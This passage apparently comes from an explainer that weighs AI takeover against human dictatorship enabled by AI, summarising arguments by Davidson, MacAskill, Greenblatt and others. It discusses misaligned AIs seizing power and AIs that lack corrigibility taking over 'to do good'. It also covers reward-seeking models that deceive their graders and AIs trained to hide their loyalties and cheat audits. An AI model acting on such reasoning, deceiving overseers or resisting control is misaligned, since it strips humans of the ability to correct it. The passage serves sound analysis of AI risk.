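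The tradeoff doesn't apply to every safety measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that slowing the race between developers, or requiring outside risk assessments before AI is released, would reduce both dangers. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits for secret loyalties and close monitoring of what AIs do, which could also expose an AI with goals of its own. The tradeoff is clearest for techniques that make AI easier to steer. Even there, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, because they examined only a few techniques and the field is changing quickly.

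### Could the ruler change course?

MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would leave some room for change, because the dictator might later reflect on his values or give up power. MacAskill doesn't expect much reflection, though, since a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. If a small group ruled together, its members might also quarrel, but a leader with loyal AIs could manage without his allies.

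Whether a dictator's change of heart would free anyone depends on how his AI is aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which the AI's goals match a person's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the person's goals change. A dictator with dynamically aligned AI could restore elections by ordering it to hold them. In the terms of *AGI and Lock-in*, his regime might be stable in the face of everything except his own decisions. If he had instead told the AI to enforce his present values whatever he said later, it would enforce them against him too. He could also prevent his own change of heart, like the religious zealot MacAskill imagines, who uses future technology to make himself permanently certain of his faith.

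An AI would come closest to retiring if it finished what it wanted to do. Some goals have limits; Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of having fun tonight. An AI with a limited goal might achieve it and then have no further use for the world. But it would also have less reason to take over in the first place, so the AIs that do seize power are more likely to have goals they can never finish.

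People usually change an AI's goals by retraining it, which requires access to the AI and, if it is powerful enough to resist, its cooperation. An AI that has seized the world against human wishes would presumably refuse both. It might still change its own goals after reflection, or several ruling AIs might come into conflict and bargain with the surviving humans, but people couldn't count on either. A dictator can at least be moved by familiar human motives such as guilt, and if his AI still takes orders, one change of mind could be enough to end the lock-in.

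### When the dictator's AI is misaligned

A dictator might wrongly believe that his AI is obedient. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country could win the race to build superintelligent AI and then lose control of it, leaving the AI in charge of everyone. An AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, especially if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Early success could also make governments complacent. Rendall and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, which many people treat as permanently reliable because it has worked so far.

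In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a coup leader has to trust his AIs at the decisive moment, because most humans oppose his plans and he can't easily use them to keep the AIs in check. Misaligned AIs could then keep the power they had won. If they gave it to him instead, the participant would take that as evidence that alignment was going well and that an AI takeover had probably never been very likely. But another participant suggested that misaligned AIs that found a human leader useful for taking over one country might go on using him while they gained more power, and get rid of him later.

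It is hard to say whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover. Under the definition of global value lock-in, the answer depends on which values could still win. If the AIs were almost certain to prevail from the day of the coup, their values were locked in that day, even if the dictator ruled for decades and never suspected it. If they were loyal on that day and drifted after later upgrades, the dictator held real power for a time, then lost it in a second takeover. By then he might have replaced every soldier and official who could have helped him resist.

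## Which would leave the worse future, an AI's values or a dictator's?

If either an AI or a dictator could keep its values in force for millions of years, it matters a great deal whose values are worse. Lifland expects an AI's civilisation to contain almost nothing that people care about, and anyone who agrees would probably prefer a human dictator. However, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a January 2025 essay from Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the AI's rule would be less bad.

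### Davidson's case against the dictator

Davidson first compares how people and AIs get their characters. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI companies can choose what to reward, and they work hard to reward answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. They can also monitor a model, sometimes including its reasoning, far more closely than any society can monitor a person. Davidson thinks today's models are already kinder, more patient and more honest than people are.

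People who seize control of the world would probably be worse than average. Davidson expects them to have more of the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). MacAskill, writing for Forethought, adds sadism and worries that a dictator might torture his enemies for entertainment. An AI with strange goals might kill everyone as a side effect, but Davidson sees little reason for it to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. A future full of deliberate torture could be worse than no future, so even a small chance of one counts heavily against the dictator.

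Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make an enormous mistake, such as mishandling an exchange of threats. An AI that had outwitted the whole world would presumably avoid such mistakes. He calls this a very big deal, but accepts that a dictator who followed AI advice would do just as well. Any dictator who had taken over with superhuman AI would have such advice, so the argument applies only to one who ignored it.

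Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the comparison of characters was fair. One pointed out that current models don't face the temptations people face. A chatbot gains nothing by cheating its user, and an AI agent with something to gain might behave much more like a person. The same reader thought Davidson had made evolution sound too simple. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer, people often offer half.

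A dictator might also be less bad than his rise to power suggests. Davidson notes that ruthless people often mistreat others because it helps them get ahead, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has less to gain from it. This wouldn't restrain a sadist, however. In an online reply to MacAskill, one reader suggested that taking over with AI might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight than past takeovers of countries did. The reader wasn't sure that such a person's values would be worse than average, and had a low opinion of average values.

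We can't learn much about this from past dictators, because they rose through armies and political parties. The head of an AI company who made its systems secretly loyal to him might be very different from Stalin. But he would still have chosen to deceive his colleagues and rule everyone else without their consent, which suggests that Davidson is at least partly right about what kind of person would seize power.

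MacAskill has two further objections to dictatorship that don't depend on the dictator's personality. A dictator doesn't have to listen to critics, and people with different moral views can no longer make deals that give each of them much of what they want. The reader replied that AI-generated persuasion might ruin public debate even if nobody seized power, and that a wise ruler could set up new ways to test his own opinions. Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, calls concentrated power "more ambiguous" than market competition, which he considers a definite problem. He thinks the world must somehow override markets to make AI safe, and that spreading power among more competitors might make this harder.

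### What a takeover tells us about the AI

An AI that has seized the world isn't a typical AI either. Its developers presumably trained it not to, so the takeover is evidence that the training failed. Davidson accepts this, and that AIs' values might vary more widely than people's. Most people like friendship, games and love, whereas nobody knows what a future AI might want. AIs could therefore be better than people on average while the ones that seize power are worse.

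Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let 1 be the value of the best possible future and 0 the value of an empty universe. Suppose 80% of AIs have good values and would create a future worth 0.8, while 20% have alien values and would create one worth 0.05. Suppose 60% of people are decent and would create a future worth 0.6, while 40% are bad and would create one worth 0.3. If we picked a ruler at random, the expected values would be:

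AI: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.65

H: (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48

Now suppose that, given the opportunity, 2% of good AIs and 20% of alien AIs would seize power, along with 1% of decent people and 5% of bad people. Out of 1,000 AIs, 16 good ones and 40 alien ones would take over. Out of 1,000 people, 6 decent ones and 20 bad ones would. The expected values become:

AI: (16 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.05) ÷ 56 = 0.26

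H: (6 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) ÷ 26 = 0.37

The human ruler is now the better prospect, although nobody's values have changed.

Davidson replies that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and human authority, and only partly on whether its long-term goals are good. An AI with excellent goals but no such respect might take over to do good. Developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it corrigible, perhaps because corrigibility is harder to instil. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI wasn't corrigible, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad.

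To represent this, suppose instead that 8% of good AIs and 12% of alien ones would seize power. Out of 1,000 AIs, 64 good ones and 24 alien ones would take over:

AI: (64 × 0.8 + 24 × 0.05) ÷ 88 = 0.60

| What we assume | AI ruler | Human ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler picked at random | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Takeover mainly reflects bad values | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| AI takeover mainly reflects failed corrigibility | 0.60 | 0.37 |

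In this example, the AI ruler leaves a better future than the dictator unless alien AIs are more than about 5.4 times as likely as good ones to seize power. The ratio was 10 in the first version and 1.5 in the second, and nobody knows the real ratio. The second version is no safer overall despite its lower ratio, since 8.8% of AIs seize power in it, compared with 5.6% in the first.

The example leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Suppose one bad dictator in ten were a sadist who would create a future worth −1, as bad as the best future is good. The human figure would fall from 0.37 to 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 for an AI whose takeover reflected bad values. Davidson's argument about cruelty could therefore decide the comparison even if sadists were fairly rare among dictators.

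A LessWrong reader raised a different problem with averages, arguing that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should care most about the cases where their work might turn failure into success. If alignment only just failed in those cases, the AIs would be more likely to have kept some human values than most AIs that seize power.

### What training gives an AI

Davidson's most serious concession is that changes in how companies train AIs could make alien values more common. He bases his picture of kind AIs on models trained largely on human writing and human feedback. Future models may do most of their later training on tasks such as writing software or playing games, where a program checks the result. That would reward drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI that took over with mainly those drives might fill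 the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone.

Davidson still thinks some training in kindness would have a lasting effect on an AI, and that the amount of this training would vary by industry. An AI built for counselling might get a lot of it and one built for logistics very little. He suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treated them as well as whether its code worked.

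The LessWrong commenter evhub thought Davidson would probably be right if companies kept to pre-training and small amounts of feedback on behaviour. But evhub expected them to rely much more on reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, as OpenAI had done with o1, and thought this would make AIs more likely to take over and worse if they did. Another commenter replied that training data matters more than the method, so developers could still control an AI's values by controlling the data.

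Davidson concedes part of evhub's worry. He accepts that AIs may learn to seek reward, and that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AIs for tricking them into thinking a job was done better than it was.

That possibility weakens his argument, which rests on how nice AIs seem. A model that had learned to please its grader would act kindly when the grader rewarded kindness, so we couldn't infer from its kindness how it would act after a takeover, with nobody grading it.

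Reward-seeking could also undermine Davidson's simulated company. Working out what earns reward might help an AI in almost any environment, while kindness would help only in some. If developers added the company as one more environment among thousands, an AI might learn to work out what each one rewards and never come to care about its colleagues. Kindness would be more likely to generalize if most of the training rewarded it, though reward-seeking would succeed there too.

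Davidson also thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn, so an AI's goals should at least be recognisable to people. One critic answered that trained networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as spotting the rulers in medical images instead of the tumours. But rulers are a human concept, so the example shows only that an AI may want the wrong thing. Another reader raised a better objection. When researchers explain a small part of a neural network in ordinary language, then replace that part with something built to follow the explanation, the replacement tends not to work. That suggests the explanation missed something, although a network could use some strange internal concepts and still have goals that people recognise.

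### Is value fragile?

An AI with recognisable goals might still create a nearly worthless future. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this worry its usual name in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, and Carlsmith discussed it in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). On this view, a good future needs many things at once, so an AI that got all but one right could lose nearly all the value. For example, an AI that cared about happiness but not variety might fill the galaxy with copies of the same pleasant moment. Most people would probably find that a terrible waste, but Dai isn't sure it would be. He thinks maximising pleasure is one of the likelier candidates for what is ultimately good, and he leaves open whether variety matters.

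If value is fragile, a dictator could easily ruin the future too, which fits MacAskill's point that human-led futures differ enormously in value. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he mentions a model he developed with Fin Moorhouse, in which the value of the future is the product of a civilisation's scores on several independent challenges. Suppose there are ten challenges, each scored from 0 to 1. An AI that scores 0.9 on nine of them and 0.05 on the last would create a future worth about 0.02, slightly less than the roughly 0.03 from a dictator who scores 0.7 on all ten.

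The fragility of value is a reason to prefer the dictator only if people reliably share the important values and AIs often miss one completely. That may be true of happiness and friendship, but it seems less likely for questions on which people already disagree, such as how to treat digital minds or who should own other star systems.

In a widely repeated estimate, Greenblatt guessed that AIs which took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control. He made the estimate in December 2023, in the discussion under Matthew Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), where he gave aliens 50–90%. Barnett thought it bizarre to trust aliens more, since AIs learn from human data and people will try to align them. Greenblatt replied that he meant only AIs that had actually taken over, and that a takeover is strong evidence that people had failed to give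 them good values.

Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed less than they seemed to. Barnett's own rough estimate was that unaligned AIs built straight away would have 15% of the value of aligned ones. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps a day on the question, so his range is best read as a considered guess.

Greenblatt gave his reasons in a separate exchange. He expected thoughtful people to converge on broadly similar values after long reflection, while training would probably give AIs messy and very specific values. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might choose ones he thought a hundred times less valuable for the same computing power. He also imagined a society in which 10% of people wanted to use vast resources for the good of others, while 90% cared mainly about status. The 90% might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving the 10% to buy most of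 the computing power cheaply.

Greenblatt was comparing AI takeover with human control in general, and a dictatorship would lose some of the advantages he describes, such as trade, since a dictator has nobody to trade with. If we take Greenblatt's imagined society and assume that only the altruistic 10% would create much of value, a dictator picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of them, and a ruthless dictator presumably has less. The expected value of his future would then be at most about 10% of the free society's, which is the bottom of the 10–30% range Greenblatt gave for AIs. A dictator might do better if he gave resources to other people or became more generous once he was safe. To use Greenblatt's range to show that an AI takeover is worse than a human one, we would also need a separate estimate for dictators.

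The dictator may have a clearer advantage when it comes to avoiding extinction. A LessWrong commenter argued that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if only to have them cower. Another participant replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity and found AIs better company than the people he replaced. The first commenter still thought survival made a huge difference, because survivors might one day recover their freedom.

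### What each view means for action

Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be much worse than a human one might accept considerable human tyranny to avoid it. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only a tenth of it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued online that a human takeover could then be good news, because it might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. On these figures, a human takeover would certainly destroy 10% of the future's value. Preventing it would leave the risk of an AI takeover, and the expected loss would be greater if that risk is above 10%.

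This assumes that a human takeover would remove the risk from AI. A reply in the same discussion argued that a coup leader would probably increase it by training AIs to hide their loyalties and cheat audits, then rushing them into the military. The reply added that protection against tampering, like audits, makes both kinds of takeover harder, so anyone unsure which is worse can support it.

*AI-enabled coups* rates such coups as about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. It also considers the risk to other countries, because someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there.

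MacAskill's 2025 Forethought proposals aim to prevent dictatorship. He wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, several companies to supply military AI, and security strict enough to limit what even senior executives can do. He would give people in autocracies communication tools that are hard to censor. He also worries about a single democracy dominating the world, since its government might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers. To prevent that, he suggests having several countries develop AGI together, or giving America's democratic allies a larger share of the chip industry. He admits that some of these measures could worsen an arms race.

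*Liberalism Forever* (2026) also argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best future. Davidson's doubts about dictators make institutions more attractive too, because good ones don't depend on finding a trustworthy ruler.

Someone persuaded by Davidson has a further reason to care about what AIs value, even if they escape human control. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing and self-governing society on Earth, and use only the resources beyond the solar system. It might also build a civilisation we would consider strange but fairly good. But training AIs to pursue good outcomes can conflict with keeping them corrigible, and he doubts that companies will work hard to improve futures in which they have lost control.

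In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said AI character mattered partly because it could affect the value of worlds where AI takes over, although he thought "most of the action" was in worlds where AI turns out as intended. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether it might be safest to give an AI no vision of the good and have it just follow instructions. MacAskill thought this was an important argument but wasn't sure it worked. Models learn from human writing about people with goals, so an AI without a goal might pick one up by accident. Training it to obey every order might also push it towards the character of a person who would do so, such as a psychopath. He regards these as questions for experiments. He also favours making AIs risk-averse, so that one with the wrong goals would be more inclined to strike a deal than to gamble on a takeover.

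Greenblatt agrees that influencing the values of AIs that might seize power could do a lot of good. He thinks keeping humans in control would do more good, because people could later create AIs with whatever values they had come to prefer. That is a strong reason to favour human control while many people share power, but under a dictator only one person's preferences would count.
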